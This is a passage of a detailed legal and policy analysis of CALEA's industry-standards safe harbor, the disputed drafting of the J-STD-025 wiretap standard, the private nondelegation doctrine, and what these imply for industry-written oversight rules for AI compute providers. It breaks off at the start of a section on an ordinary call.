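# CALEA's Industry-Standards Safe Harbor, the J-Standard Dispute, and Industry-Written Rules for Compute Providers

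## Wiretap law and the duties CALEA created

The *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA), which the U.S. Congress passed in 1994, requires American telephone carriers to be technically able to carry out court-ordered surveillance. It states in general terms what a carrier's network must do for the police, so somebody has to turn those terms into specifications that a manufacturer can build to. Any law that orders private networks to be open to oversight raises the question of who should write the technical rules. The police know what they want to see but may ask for more than the law allows, and the companies that understand the equipment would rather not pay to change it.

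Congress let industry write the first technical standards for complying with CALEA. A carrier that meets a published industry standard counts as compliant (the safe harbor), and anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can petition the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates telephone and radio communications, to set the requirements itself. Industry bodies published their standard, J-STD-025, in December 1997. The FBI thought it gave law enforcement too little surveillance capability, while privacy groups thought it gave too much, and the dispute went through the FCC to a federal appeals court. The same question of who should write the technical requirements would arise if lawmakers gave oversight duties to compute providers, the companies that rent out large-scale computing power for training or running AI models.

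### Two kinds of surveillance order

American law treats call content, meaning what the parties say or send, differently from the record of whom they called. To intercept content, the police need an order under Title III of the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act of 1968. Judge Tatel explained the conditions in *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2000), the appeals court decision in the J-STD-025 dispute. A judge must find that normal investigative methods have failed, look unlikely to succeed or would be too dangerous. The judge must also find probable cause to believe three things: that someone is committing, has committed or is about to commit one of a list of crimes; that the wiretap will pick up particular communications about that crime; and that the suspect commonly uses the line or the line is being used in connection with the crime.

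*Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age* (1995), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes further safeguards on wiretap orders in federal cases. A senior Justice Department official approves the application before it goes to a court. An order normally lasts 30 days, agents must keep their interception of unrelated conversations to a minimum, and the recordings go to the court under seal. The judge issues two orders, one authorizing the agency to listen and one directing the carrier to set up the interception. Network design affects the second order because a carrier can hand over only the communications its equipment can isolate.

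A pen register order is much easier to get. A pen register records the numbers dialed from a line, and a trap and trace device records the numbers of incoming calls. To get an order for either, Tatel noted, a law enforcement officer need only certify that the information is likely to be relevant to an ongoing criminal investigation. The Supreme Court held in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, does not protect dialed numbers, because callers voluntarily give them to the telephone company. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 later added the requirement for a court order.

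CALEA calls this second kind of material call-identifying information, which it defines as any dialing or signaling information that shows the "origin, direction, destination, or termination" of a communication that a subscriber makes or receives over a carrier's equipment or service. The definition matters because officers can obtain most call-identifying information by certifying its relevance, but they need probable cause to obtain content.

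The two can't always be told apart by the signals in the network. A caller who reaches a calling-card service and keys in a friend's number has dialed a telephone number, while one who reaches a bank's automated line and keys in an account number has communicated something to the bank. Both produce tones on the same voice channel. Congress did not define "origin," "direction," "destination" or "termination," so whoever wrote the technical standard would have to decide which network signals those words cover. That decision would help determine what the police could obtain on the lower showing.

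### Why wiretaps became harder

For decades, officers with a court order tapped a phone by attaching "alligator clips" to the terminals of the target's line and listening. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that this simple method worked partly because AT&T controlled much of the national system, which ran on its standards, protocols and equipment designs. In 1984 an antitrust settlement separated AT&T from its regional companies, and carriers and services multiplied. Digital switches also spread, from nearly half of the major telephone companies' switches in 1989 to 80 percent in 1993.

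Several new technologies defeated the old method. Multiplexing divides calls into short segments and sends them in turn over a shared line, so a clip on the wire no longer picks up one continuous conversation. With call forwarding, the switch redirects an incoming call before it reaches the subscriber's line, so an agent listening on that line hears nothing. With speed dialing, the subscriber presses only one or two digits, and the full number is stored in the carrier's switch. Cellular telephones have no fixed pair of wires. The practical place to intercept their calls is the mobile switching center, the exchange that routes them, but it had a limited number of access ports for police to connect to. Manufacturers had sized their switches for growth in subscribers without allowing for wiretaps.

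The FBI brought Congress a count of the damage. The House Judiciary Committee, in *Telecommunications Carrier Assistance to the Government* (1994), its report on the bill that became CALEA, printed a summary of 183 cases in which federal, state or local agencies had met technical problems with authorized surveillance:

| Problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Cellular port capacity | 54 |
| No capture of dialed digits at the same time as the audio | 33 |
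| Speed dialing, voice dialing or call waiting | 20 |
| Voice mail | 12 |
| Call forwarding | 10 |
| Long-distance calls to or from a cellular telephone | 4 |
| Direct inward dialing, where the carrier could not separate one customer's calls | 4 |
| Digital Centrex, where the carrier could not separate the target's calls | 4 |
| Other | 42 |
| Total | 183 |

The largest group of problems concerns a shortage of ports, a capacity issue that has little to do with digital encoding. The committee said that the problems went well beyond the switch from analog to digital, and that call forwarding had long obstructed wiretaps on analog networks too.

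The FBI's first, informal survey found 91 incidents. Some people still doubted that there was a problem, so the FBI went back to the agencies and returned with 183. It gave the details to the congressional subcommittees in confidence, so outsiders could see only the categories. The chart also omits the number of successful wiretaps, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. *Electronic Surveillance* (1994), testimony by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), drew on interviews with police, telephone companies and manufacturers and was more moderate. It found that agencies could still carry out most court-approved wiretaps, but that they reported delayed investigations and orders they had not pursued because of the technology.

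The best evidence for the FBI's case probably came from the telephone industry. Senator Patrick Leahy asked Roy Neel, president of the United States Telephone Association, whether the police would soon lose a great deal of their ability to wiretap. Neel replied that for a number of new services this was "probably true." By then the two sides largely agreed that a problem existed, but not on its size. GAO found that law enforcement agencies had reasonably defined the capabilities they needed but had not yet specified precisely how many simultaneous interceptions they wanted.

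### What carriers must be able to do

Before 1994 carriers had to help with wiretaps, but no court had decided whether they had to design their networks to allow them. Title III originally contained no duty to assist, and in 1970 a federal appeals court sided with a telephone company that had refused to help the FBI. Congress added the duty within months. The Supreme Court read it broadly in 1977, and the 1986 privacy statute extended wiretap law to e-mail and cellular calls, but neither settled the design question. The FBI then sought legislation. A speaker in the U.S. Senate's *Administration's Digital Telephony Proposal* (1992) said companies feared that the early proposals would harm the security and privacy of their systems and their own competitiveness. According to the House Judiciary Committee, the original versions would have kept services off the market if the police could not tap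 them, and earlier drafts covered every provider of electronic communications, which meant every business and institution in the country.

CALEA is narrower. Section 103 has four capability duties, which apply to equipment, facilities and services that let a customer originate, terminate or direct communications. Under a court order or other lawful authorization, a carrier must be able to:

1. isolate a subscriber's communications, to the exclusion of everyone else's, and enable the government to intercept them as they happen, or later if the government accepts that;
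2. isolate call-identifying information that is "reasonably available" to the carrier, and enable the government to get it before, during or immediately after the communication, in a way that ties it to the communication it belongs to;
3. deliver both in a format that the government can transmit to a place away from the carrier's premises;
4. do all of this unobtrusively and with minimal interference to service, while protecting the privacy and security of communications that the government has no authority to intercept, and the secrecy of the surveillance itself.

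The second duty has an exception for location. An officer who has only pen register authority may not receive information that discloses the subscriber's location, except to the extent that it can be determined from the telephone number. The duty also uses the phrase "reasonably available," which Congress did not define. The House committee explained that a carrier need not modify its system to provide information that is not already reasonably available, but that explanation relies on the same undefined phrase.

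Because of the fourth duty, a carrier can violate section 103 by delivering too much as well as too little. It would violate the section if it passed along a neighbor's calls with the target's, or if it missed half the target's calls.

Each carrier's duties also extend only to what it controls. The committee wrote that it was not promising the police "one-stop shopping." The subscriber's carrier must isolate a forwarded call that reaches its system, but if the network sends the call to a different carrier, the first carrier need only make sure that the police can find out which company now has it.

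Congress also barred law enforcement agencies from using CALEA to require a specific design or forbid a new feature. A carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. Section 105 requires a carrier employee to take part in activating any interception at the carrier's switching premises. According to the U.S. Code, the duties took effect four years after enactment, on October 25, 1998. A carrier that failed to meet them risked civil fines of up to $10,000 a day.

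### Preserving the old ability

The House Judiciary Committee said the bill balanced three policies: preserving a narrowly focused capability for authorized interception, protecting privacy as technology became more revealing, and avoiding impeding new communications services. Wiretap law had balanced the first two since 1968. The third responded to the competitive industry that had developed since the breakup of AT&T.

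CALEA was meant to keep the reach of surveillance the same. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, testified that the bill would give the police "no more and no less" access to information than they had in the past, and the committee wrote that the requirements were to be "both a floor and a ceiling." The committee also asked industry, law enforcement and the FCC to interpret the requirements narrowly. The Act therefore did not change what an officer must show to get either kind of order.

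This test gives engineers less definite guidance than it seems to. For example, an agent tapping a suspect's analog line never heard calls that the switch had forwarded elsewhere, so in one sense access to those calls was new. Yet the committee stated plainly that the bill covered call forwarding. It must have been thinking of the general ability to follow a suspect's calls, whatever the equipment. With a goal that general, people can reasonably disagree about whether access to a given signal restores an ability the police had lost or adds one they never had. Much of the later dispute over J-STD-025 was about this question.

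CALEA does not apply to information services, which the statute defines as the offering of a capability for generating, storing, processing, retrieving or otherwise handling information via telecommunications. The committee's examples were e-mail providers, on-line services such as Prodigy and America-On-Line, and Internet service providers. The Act also excludes private networks, such as those linking banks' cash machines. An excluded provider that receives a wiretap order must still cooperate, but it need not design its system to allow wiretaps. The Act can also cover only part of a product. With voicemail, for example, it covers the redirection of a call to the mailbox but not the storage of the message.

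The FCC can extend CALEA to a service that replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service if it finds that doing so is in the public interest, but any information services the provider offers remain exempt. Under this wording, CALEA probably wouldn't cover a compute provider, which sells storage and processing. The issue for such companies is whether a new law should use CALEA's method.

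### The parties, and two ways to fail

Carriers bear the duties and much of the cost. Congress authorized $500 million to pay for changes to equipment already in place at the start of 1995, but carriers would generally have to pay for later equipment. Their trade associations, chiefly the United States Telephone Association (later the United States Telecom Association) and the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association, represented them in Congress, before the FCC and in court. Section 106 requires equipment manufacturers to supply the necessary features on a reasonably timely basis and at a reasonable charge. Four manufacturers, AT&T, Ericsson, Northern Telecom and Siemens Stromberg-Carlson, made most of the electronic switches.

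A subcommittee of the Telecommunications Industry Association (TIA), the standards body at the center of the dispute, developed J-STD-025. TIA is both an accredited standard-setting organization, with formal procedures for balloting drafts, and the association that represents American manufacturers of telecommunications equipment.

The Attorney General has the formal role on the government's side but delegated much of it to the FBI, which set up a liaison unit of 70 to 80 people to work with industry. The FBI had published its own list of surveillance requirements in 1992 and kept revising it. The Office of Technology Assessment cautioned that the list was law enforcement's interpretation of the Act and that some carriers disagreed with parts of it. The FCC, which is independent of both law enforcement and the companies, can replace an industry standard.

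Four privacy groups also took part in the dispute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the American Civil Liberties Union. They could do so because the statute lets "any other person," and not just a government agency, challenge a standard. According to the FCC's *Third Report and Order* (1999), which ruled on the challenges, the Justice Department and the FBI called the standard underinclusive and asked for nine more capabilities, while the four groups called it overinclusive and objected to two that it already contained.

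One side feared capture and the other feared overreach. Capture means that a party with a stake in a standard controls it, so that the standard serves that party instead of the statute's purpose. Overreach means using a standard, or agency power, to impose duties beyond those the statute authorizes. On costs, some members of the House Judiciary Committee warned against "goldplating" in additional views attached to the committee's report. They meant the government asking for upgrades it did not need, or industry getting law enforcement to pay for modernizing its networks.

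Government as well as industry can capture a standards body. The FBI could do it by wearing down the body's members, and the result would be a published industry standard that overreaches. Still, the usual worry about an industry-written standard is that it will require too little of industry. The committee openly accepted that risk because companies whose competitive future depended on innovation would have a key role in interpreting the requirements, and so could find ways to meet them without holding up new services. The companies' interest in innovation is a reason to trust their engineering, but also to check their reading of the law. Judged by the floor and the ceiling, a standard that leaves the police with less than they had before suggests capture by industry, and one that gives them more is overreach, whoever wrote it.

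## How section 107 turns an industry standard into legal compliance

Section 107 of CALEA (47 U.S.C. 1006) connects the carriers' four capability duties to the technical standards that engineers work from. It lets private bodies write those standards but not require anyone to follow them. The U.S. Code credits the section only to the 1994 Act, so Congress seems not to have amended it since.

### The clauses in order

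Section 107(a)(1) requires the Attorney General, in coordination with other law enforcement agencies, to consult the industry's associations and standard-setting organizations, representatives of users of telecommunications equipment, and state utility commissions. Industry has no matching duty to reach agreement with law enforcement, and law enforcement cannot veto what a standards body publishes. RCR Wireless reported in *McCollum Backs Off Some CALEA Changes* that the Personal Communications Industry Association issued a standard for one-way paging before the October 1998 deadline and called it a safe harbor, although law enforcement had not endorsed it. Section 107 did not require that endorsement.

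The safe harbor is in section 107(a)(2). A carrier "shall be found to be in compliance" with section 103 if it complies with publicly available technical requirements or standards that an industry association, a standard-setting organization or the FCC has adopted to meet that section. Equipment manufacturers and companies that supply support services get the same protection for their own duties under section 106. The provision sets no conditions on accreditation, voting rules or who sits on the drafting committee.

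The protection covers only capability requirements. A carrier that follows the standard must still be able to carry out the number of simultaneous interceptions that the Attorney General specifies under section 104, and have one of its own employees take part in activating each one. It must also give the police whatever help a wiretap order requires.

The clause requires the industry body to have adopted its standard "to meet the requirements of section 103," which could refer to the body's purpose or the standard's actual effect. If it means the effect, the safe harbor gives a carrier almost no protection, because the carrier would have to prove that it satisfied section 103 anyway. The House Judiciary Committee described the protected standards as ones "designed in good faith" to implement the requirements, which supports the purpose reading. Under that reading, a carrier keeps its protection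 even if the standard falls short, until the FCC replaces it. The words "good faith" are not in the Act, however, so a court faced with a sham standard would have to infer a good-faith requirement.

Section 107(a)(3) covers technologies that have no standard. A carrier may deploy them without waiting for one, but it must still meet section 103.

Under section 107(b), a government agency or any other person may petition the FCC to set technical requirements by rule if industry bodies fail to issue a standard or if the petitioner believes the standard is deficient. The committee expected carriers and public interest groups, as well as the police, to use this right. The Act does not define "deficient" or set a deadline for the FCC to answer a deficiency petition, although section 109 gives the FCC only a year to decide whether compliance is reasonably achievable for a given piece of equipment.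 The standard continues to protect carriers while a petition is pending, because nothing in section 107 suspends it.

Any rule that the FCC adopts in response must:

1. satisfy section 103 in a cost-effective way;
2. keep communications private and secure where the government has no authority to intercept them;
3. minimize the cost of compliance for residential ratepayers;
4. serve the national policy of encouraging new technologies and services;
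5. give carriers reasonable time and conditions for moving to the new standard, and define their duties during the transition.

Of the criteria the FCC must apply, only the requirement to meet section 103 calls for surveillance capability, and it must be met by cost-effective methods. Congress did not rank the criteria or say what the FCC should do when they conflict. The committee's explanation of the bill mentions privacy, new technologies and transition time but neither of the cost criteria, so Congress probably added those later.

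The five criteria apply only to the FCC's rules. A standards body must try to meet the requirements of section 103, which already include a duty to protect privacy, but it doesn't have to show that it chose cost-effective methods or kept telephone bills down. The FCC therefore has to justify a correction more fully than industry had to justify the original standard, as the FCC found after revising J-STD-025 in 1999.

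Under section 107(c), a carrier could ask the FCC for one or more extensions of up to two years each for equipment that it installed or proposed to install before the capability duties took effect. It had to show that it could not reasonably comply using the technology available in the compliance period.

### Designs and fines

Section 103 bars police who dislike a standard from imposing their own design on carriers or manufacturers. The committee added that a carrier need not make every component of its network comply, so long as the police can intercept each communication at some point.

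The bar does not mention the FCC, which can set technical requirements if someone petitions it. An agency that wants a new capability in every switch therefore cannot order manufacturers to build it and must persuade either the standards body or the FCC.

The fine of up to $10,000 a day can run only from the day a court orders the company to comply, or from a later date the court sets, according to the penalty provision, 18 U.S.C. 2522, as reproduced by FindLaw. The Attorney General can sue for such an order even when no particular wiretap has failed. Before issuing the order, the court must find under section 108 that the police have no reasonably available alternative, such as another technology or another carrier's facilities. It must also find that compliance is reasonably achievable with available technology, or would have been if the company had acted in time. It must then allow a reasonable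 time to comply.

At the maximum rate, a year of noncompliance would cost $3.65 million, which a large carrier could probably afford. The committee noted that a court making the same findings could also bar the introduction of a technology, and a carrier launching a new service might fear a ban more than the fine.

### Three carriers and one missing signal

Suppose agents have a Title III order for a suspect who forwards his calls to a second telephone. A published industry standard calls for the switch to send the agents each forwarded conversation, with a message in a set format giving the number the call went to. The agents also want a signal whenever the suspect turns forwarding on or off, which the standard leaves out. Three carriers decline to provide that signal, and the Attorney General asks a court to enforce CALEA against each.

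A carrier that follows the standard must prove that an industry body adopted the document to meet section 103, that the document is publicly available, and that its switch does what the document specifies. It does not have to prove that section 103 does not require the missing signal. If it proves these three things, the court must find it in compliance. The agents' disagreement is with the standard, so they have to take it to the FCC. If the FCC adds the signal, the carrier gets a transition period to install it.

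A carrier may meet section 103 another way, such as by picking up the same information elsewhere in its network and sending it in its own format. The committee wrote that compliance with industry standards was "voluntary, not compulsory." But the carrier must then show that its system meets section 103 itself. The system must be able to isolate the suspect's calls from everybody else's, tie each forwarded number to the right call, deliver the calls and numbers in a form that the police can transmit elsewhere, and protect the privacy of other customers. The carrier must also justify the missing signal by arguing either that it is not call-identifying information or that it is not reasonably available to the carrier. The industry standard is some evidence for that argument, but the judge need not accept it.

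A carrier that offers call forwarding on a new kind of network, one no standards body has covered, may start selling the service without anyone's permission. To show that it complies, it must prove the same things as a carrier using its own method, but without a published standard to compare its system with. It can petition the FCC to write a standard, or ask the FCC to find under section 109 that compliance is not reasonably achievable. In deciding a section 109 request, the FCC weighs ten listed factors, including public safety, telephone rates, privacy, competition and the carrier's finances, along with any others it thinks appropriate. If the FCC agrees with the carrier and the Attorney General does not pay the extra cost, the carrier counts as compliant.

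The Act does not say who bears the burden of proof when the government asks a court for an enforcement order. Presumably the government would have to show a violation, since it is asking for the order, and a carrier claiming the safe harbor would have to show that it qualifies. In practice, a carrier inside the safe harbor would argue about whether its equipment matches a specification, which engineers can test, while a carrier outside it would have to argue about what "call-identifying information" and "reasonably available" mean.

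### What the arrangement rewards

For most carriers, following the standard is the cheapest way to be sure of complying. It also suits the few manufacturers that make most of the switches, because they can build one product for all their customers. A small carrier that buys its switches from one of these manufacturers may have no practical alternative, even if the law allows one.

The companies that write the standard also pay for most of what it requires. If the Attorney General did not agree to pay for changes to a carrier's older equipment, that equipment counted as compliant until the carrier replaced or significantly upgraded it. The committee reported GAO's 1994 testimony that the cost of compliance would depend largely on the details of the standards. Companies drafting the standard were therefore deciding their own future costs. If they left a capability out, nobody relying on the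 standard had to build it until the FCC ruled otherwise. The committee had also given them a respectable reason to leave things out by asking everyone to read the requirements narrowly.

Without a standard, every carrier would have to defend its system against the text of section 103 alone, and the police could ask the FCC to write the rules. A standard that required very little would also prompt a petition, and industry might like the FCC's version less. Industry's safest course is probably to write the narrowest standard it can defend before the FCC.

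Objectors have the harder task because they must explain what is wrong with the standard and persuade the FCC to adopt a rule that meets all five criteria, probably over the opposition of companies that have already designed equipment around the existing document. The FBI has the staff for this, while a privacy group has the same legal right but usually much less money, and it may need engineers as well as lawyers. Delay favors whoever likes the standard as it is, since police must wait for any capability it wrongly omits and subscribers stay exposed to any it wrongly requires.

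Still, objectors are in a better position under section 107 than they were before it. The committee recalled that the local telephone monopoly and the police used to settle technical problems between themselves, without public knowledge or legislative oversight. Objectors can now take the dispute to an agency that must decide in public and whose decisions a court can review.

### Public power in private hands

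The words "shall be found" raise a constitutional problem because they let a standard written by a trade association decide a court case. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, American courts forbid giving private parties unsupervised governmental authority. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the rule to two disputes over coal.

In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that set wages and hours for coal miners on the basis of agreements between the largest producers and mine workers. The Court called this delegation "in its most obnoxious form" because private businesses were making rules for companies whose interests might be adverse to their own. Congress then amended the law so that boards of producers could propose minimum prices, but a federal commission could approve, disapprove or modify them.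 The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards functioned "subordinately" to the commission.

The drafters of CALEA expected a challenge of this kind. The House Judiciary Committee cited a 1908 decision in which the Supreme Court let the American Railway Association set the standard height of drawbars, the bars that couple freight cars together. It also cited appeals court decisions that let private organizations help write health and safety standards and let the beef industry devise its own strategies for carrying out government policy. The Committee considered section 107 acceptable because carriers could comply in some other way and the FCC could reject industry's standard and substitute its own.

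The most important recent case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The FCC charges carriers a share of their revenue to subsidize communications services for poor and rural customers, among others. A private nonprofit company estimates the program's costs and adds up the carriers' projected revenues, and the FCC uses those figures to set the rate. The challengers argued that the agency rubber-stamped the company's figures. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for six of the nine justices, answered that it was enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect without "an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given."

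Section 107 differs from the arrangement the Court described because an industry standard protects carriers as soon as it is adopted and publicly available, and the FCC need not review it unless somebody petitions. However, the Court found only that the arrangement before it was sufficient, and did not hold that every lawful arrangement must include prior approval.

Section 107 would probably survive a challenge based on *Carter Coal*. In that case, a small producer would have had to pay wages that its larger rivals had helped to set. A small carrier can ignore J-STD-025, because its legal duties come from section 103, which Congress wrote, and its rivals cannot add to those duties by voting for a longer standard. The FCC can also replace the standard, which puts the private body under a public agency's authority, even if the agency acts late.

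The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 created a riskier arrangement. It empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to make and enforce national rules for thoroughbred racing. The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit struck the law down because the Authority's rulemaking was not subordinate to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as the judges recalled in a June 2026 opinion published by FindLaw. Congress amended the law to let the FTC reject the Authority's rules, and a lower court held that this cured the problem, according to Bloomberg Law's *Federal Horseracing Law Ruled Unconstitutional by Fifth Circuit* (2026).

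The dispute then turned to the Authority's power to open investigations, impose fines and sue people in federal court without first asking the FTC. The Fifth Circuit held in June 2026 that this power was unconstitutional, reasoning that the FTC's review came too late because penalties take effect at once unless an official suspends them. The Sixth Circuit rejected a challenge to the same law. It reasoned that an administrative law judge, and potentially the FTC, can review the Authority's sanctions, and that the FTC could write rules to supervise the Authority more closely. The Congressional Research Service reported that requests for Supreme Court review were pending in September 2026.

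CALEA differs greatly from the horseracing law in how it is enforced, and that difference probably protects it from the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, even though the FCC also reviews a telephone standard after it has taken effect. TIA cannot investigate a carrier, fine it or take it to court for ignoring J-STD-025. Only a court can impose a CALEA fine, and only after it has ordered the carrier to comply with the Act.

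The case for section 107 is weaker for people other than the carriers. Carriers can choose whether to follow the standard, but the subscribers whose information they hand over and the police who depend on what they deliver cannot. If a standards body misreads section 103, these people must accept the mistake unless they can persuade the FCC to correct it. The constitutional defense therefore depends on the right to petition. Without it, a private association could excuse its own members from a federal duty and nobody could overrule it.

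Nobody seems to have pressed this objection in the J-STD-025 litigation. The challengers' arguments, as Tatel set them out in 2000, concerned privacy, cost and the FCC's authority. It is unclear how long the doctrine will last in its present form. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the Court's 2025 opinion but wrote separately that nothing in the Constitution's text appears to support a flat rule against private delegations.

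### Whether a standard for sale is "publicly available"

The safe harbor applies only to "publicly available" standards, a phrase CALEA does not define. Many standards bodies sell their documents to help pay for drafting them. A carrier can easily afford a copy, but a subscriber who wants to know what her telephone company can give the police may not want to pay for one.

The Act's wording suggests that a standard qualifies if anyone can buy it. Elsewhere in CALEA, Congress required the Attorney General to publish capacity requirements in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of official notices, but it did not require the same for industry standards. People also ordinarily call something available when it is for sale.

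The purpose of section 107 supports the opposite conclusion. The committee wanted the section to bring "openness and accountability" to the search for solutions to wiretap problems. Any person may petition against a deficient standard, but that right is worth little to someone who cannot afford to read the document. A modest price is probably acceptable, while a standard that a trade association shows only to its members should fail the test. It is hard to say how high a price would be too high.

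Most American law on access to private standards concerns incorporation by reference, in which an agency makes a private document binding by citing it in a regulation. The Freedom of Information Act treats such a document as published if it is "reasonably available" to the people it affects and the Director of the Federal Register approves. A document can be reasonably available without being free. In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington held that a nonprofit could post such standards online without the owners' permission, because noncommercial copying of standards incorporated into law was fair use. The standards bodies kept their copyrights and did not have to give their documents away.

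These rules fit section 107 only loosely, because CALEA does not incorporate J-STD-025 or any other named document. It gives legal effect to whatever qualifying standard an industry body adopts. A standards body could argue that its document is not law, since carriers may ignore it. A reader who wants to know whether a carrier has obeyed the law could reply that the document settles that question. The reader's argument is stronger once the FCC has ordered changes to a standard by rule, because some of the standard's requirements then come from a public agency. A legislature borrowing from section 107 could avoid the dispute by requiring the standards body to post the full text for free.

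## How J-STD-025 was written and what it specifies

TIA's subcommittee TR45.2 began work on a surveillance standard in early 1995, a few months after Congress passed CALEA. The standard was for wireline telephone companies, cellular carriers and carriers offering broadband Personal Communications Services (PCS), a newer kind of mobile telephone service. Industry and law enforcement both took part in the drafting, according to the FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (1998), which set out the agency's preliminary views on the dispute.

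The companies asked the FBI to describe the connection it wanted between a carrier's network and the equipment on which police would receive intercepted calls. In 1996 the FBI gave the subcommittee a document called the Electronic Surveillance Interface, which covered the delivery of both call content and call-identifying information. CALEA barred the FBI from requiring a particular design, so the document was only a recommendation.

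The Justice Department and the FBI later told the FCC that the industry's first working draft had contained all nine capabilities on the punch list of additions they were by then asking the agency to order. Michael Warren, who ran the FBI's CALEA section, had given Congress a similar account in October 1997. RCR Wireless' *Congress Questions Industry, FBI on Lack of CALEA Progress* reports his testimony that he had liked the first version and that the FBI withdrew its support when "critical requirements" were removed. Both accounts come from the government, and a working draft is not binding. If both accounts are accurate, the companies had at least considered the disputed capabilities before deciding that the law did not require them.

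### Who voted, and under whose rules

By the spring of 1997 TR45.2 had a final draft, which it put to a vote under the procedures of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the private organization that accredits American standards bodies. Every participant in the drafting could vote, including law enforcement agencies. They unanimously opposed the draft, and it failed. The FBI attached a long critique to its ballot, proposing specific changes and listing missing capabilities, eleven at first and later nine.

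In July the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association told the FCC that the process had deadlocked. It asked the agency to set the standard and attached the industry draft, which it said fully met CALEA's requirements. This first deficiency petition came from the carriers' side and was based on industry's failure to produce a standard. The FCC eventually dismissed it because industry had by then published one.

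TR45.2 meanwhile held more meetings and revised the draft. It accepted several of the FBI's changes but none of the punch list items.

The standard was apparently defeated again that autumn. Gregson's trade-press article *Law Enforcement Kills Wiretap Standard, CALEA Funds on Hold* reported that law enforcement had blocked it "for the second time," with 186 votes against and 26 industry votes in favor. Some in industry suggested that law enforcement had drummed up the votes. Barry Smith, an FBI spokesman, scoffed at this, saying that CALEA affected state and local agencies as well as federal ones, and that they had a right to be heard. At a House hearing in October, Representative Bill McCollum said it sounded as if the FBI had used "the system legitimately to stuff the ballot box." Warren denied that the FBI had derailed the process.

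The FCC's history of the drafting includes only the spring defeat and gives no vote count. But RCR Wireless described the version that members were voting on in October as the third, which fits Gregson's account. So there were probably three votes, and the count of 186 to 26 is from the second.

The evidence that the FBI organized the opposition is circumstantial, and the accusation came from the losing side. But the FBI submitted its spring critique on behalf of the whole law enforcement community, and it is hard to believe that so many police agencies independently decided to vote on a technical interface document. Even if the FBI recruited them, McCollum's remark suggests that the rules allowed it.

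The deadlock was a serious problem for the carriers because they had to comply with CALEA by October 1998 and manufacturers had no agreed design to build. Congress had appropriated only $100 million of the $500 million it had authorized for changes to older equipment. Gregson reported that Representative Harold Rogers, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the money, had told both sides not to count on more until they settled their differences.

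TR45.2 got around the police vote by recommending that the revised draft become an interim standard, to be voted on under TIA's procedures instead of ANSI's. TIA would publish it jointly with Committee T1, another telecommunications standards group. An interim standard is valid for only three years, and ANSI regards it as for "trial use." No law enforcement agency belonged to TIA or Committee T1, so only companies could vote. They approved the draft unanimously, and the two bodies published J-STD-025 in December 1997. Warren had already told Congress that the FBI would challenge the standard in court if it passed.

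The interim label put the carriers at very little disadvantage. Section 107 sets no conditions on how an industry association votes, so a trial document that the police had no vote on could provide the same safe harbor as a full national standard. TIA lists an ANSI-designated edition as published in December 2000, three years after the first edition.

Neither kind of vote was a good test of whether the standard met section 103. Law enforcement could defeat any draft it disliked when every participating police agency had a ballot, and restricting ballots to members let industry pass any draft it liked. The unanimous result in the last vote shows that the companies found the standard acceptable, but it isn't evidence that the standard met the law's requirements, since the people who thought it inadequate could not vote.

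Privacy groups seem to have had no part in the drafting. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union complained to the FCC that the proceedings were effectively closed to anyone outside industry and law enforcement. The FCC later wrote that the spring ballot had gone to all interested participants, but that does not show that they included any privacy group. In August 1997 the Center for Democracy and Technology and the Electronic Frontier Foundation filed comments on the cellular association's petition. They generally supported the draft but wanted the provisions on subscribers' location and on packet data removed. By then TR45.2 had been working for more than two years, and both provisions stayed in.

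### The parts of the system

TIA's *Lawfully Authorized Electronic Surveillance* (2002) is a draft of the revised standard. It identifies the capabilities that the FCC's 1999 order added, and most of its worked examples still show the original design. That design divides a wiretap into five functions:

1. The access function picks up the subject's communications and call-identifying information inside the carrier's network.
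2. The delivery function sends them to the police, and checks that each agency gets only what its order authorizes.
3. The collection function is the police equipment that receives and processes them.
4. The carrier's administration function controls access and delivery.
5. Law enforcement's administration function controls collection.

J-STD-025 specifies only the connection between delivery and collection. The carrier and its manufacturer decide how a switch finds the subject's calls and passes them to the delivery equipment. A carrier can even use a conventional tap on the local line if that gives the agency everything it needs. This freedom suited an industry with several switch makers and was consistent with CALEA's ban on designs imposed by the police.

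The access function consists of one or more intercept access points. TIA defined each as a point in the system "where some of the communications or call-identifying information" of the subject are accessed. The original standard had four types. One picked up the content of ordinary calls, and another picked up the call-identifying information for those calls. A third picked up packet data, and the fourth reported which carrier was serving a mobile subscriber.

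Two kinds of channel run from the delivery function to the police. A call content channel carries the conversation itself, with both speakers together or on separate channels. A call data channel carries short, standardized messages that report events, such as the subject placing a call or someone answering it. Agents with a Title III order can get both, while those with just a pen register order should get only the call-identifying information, which normally travels on the data channel.

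The channels do not match the legal categories exactly, however. The standard lets a carrier send some content, such as a mobile subscriber's text messages, over the data channel. To comply with a pen register order, a carrier must therefore check what it sends over the data channel as well as switch off the content channel.

The original standard had ten kinds of message, plus an optional one for testing the connection. Every message identified the surveillance case and the time of the event. A message about a particular call also carried a call identity, a label assigned by the switch. Police equipment used this label to match the message with the right content channel, since messages and content could travel over separate networks and arrive at different times. This was how the standard met CALEA's requirement that agents be able to associate call-identifying information with the communication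 it belongs to.

An agency bears the risk of ordering too few channels. If every content channel is busy when the subject makes a call, the system ignores the request for a channel, even if one becomes free a minute later. If the data channel is congested, the carrier may discard messages. The standard does not require carriers to synchronize their equipment's clocks or to provide a way to show that nobody altered a message on its way to the police.

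### An ordinary call

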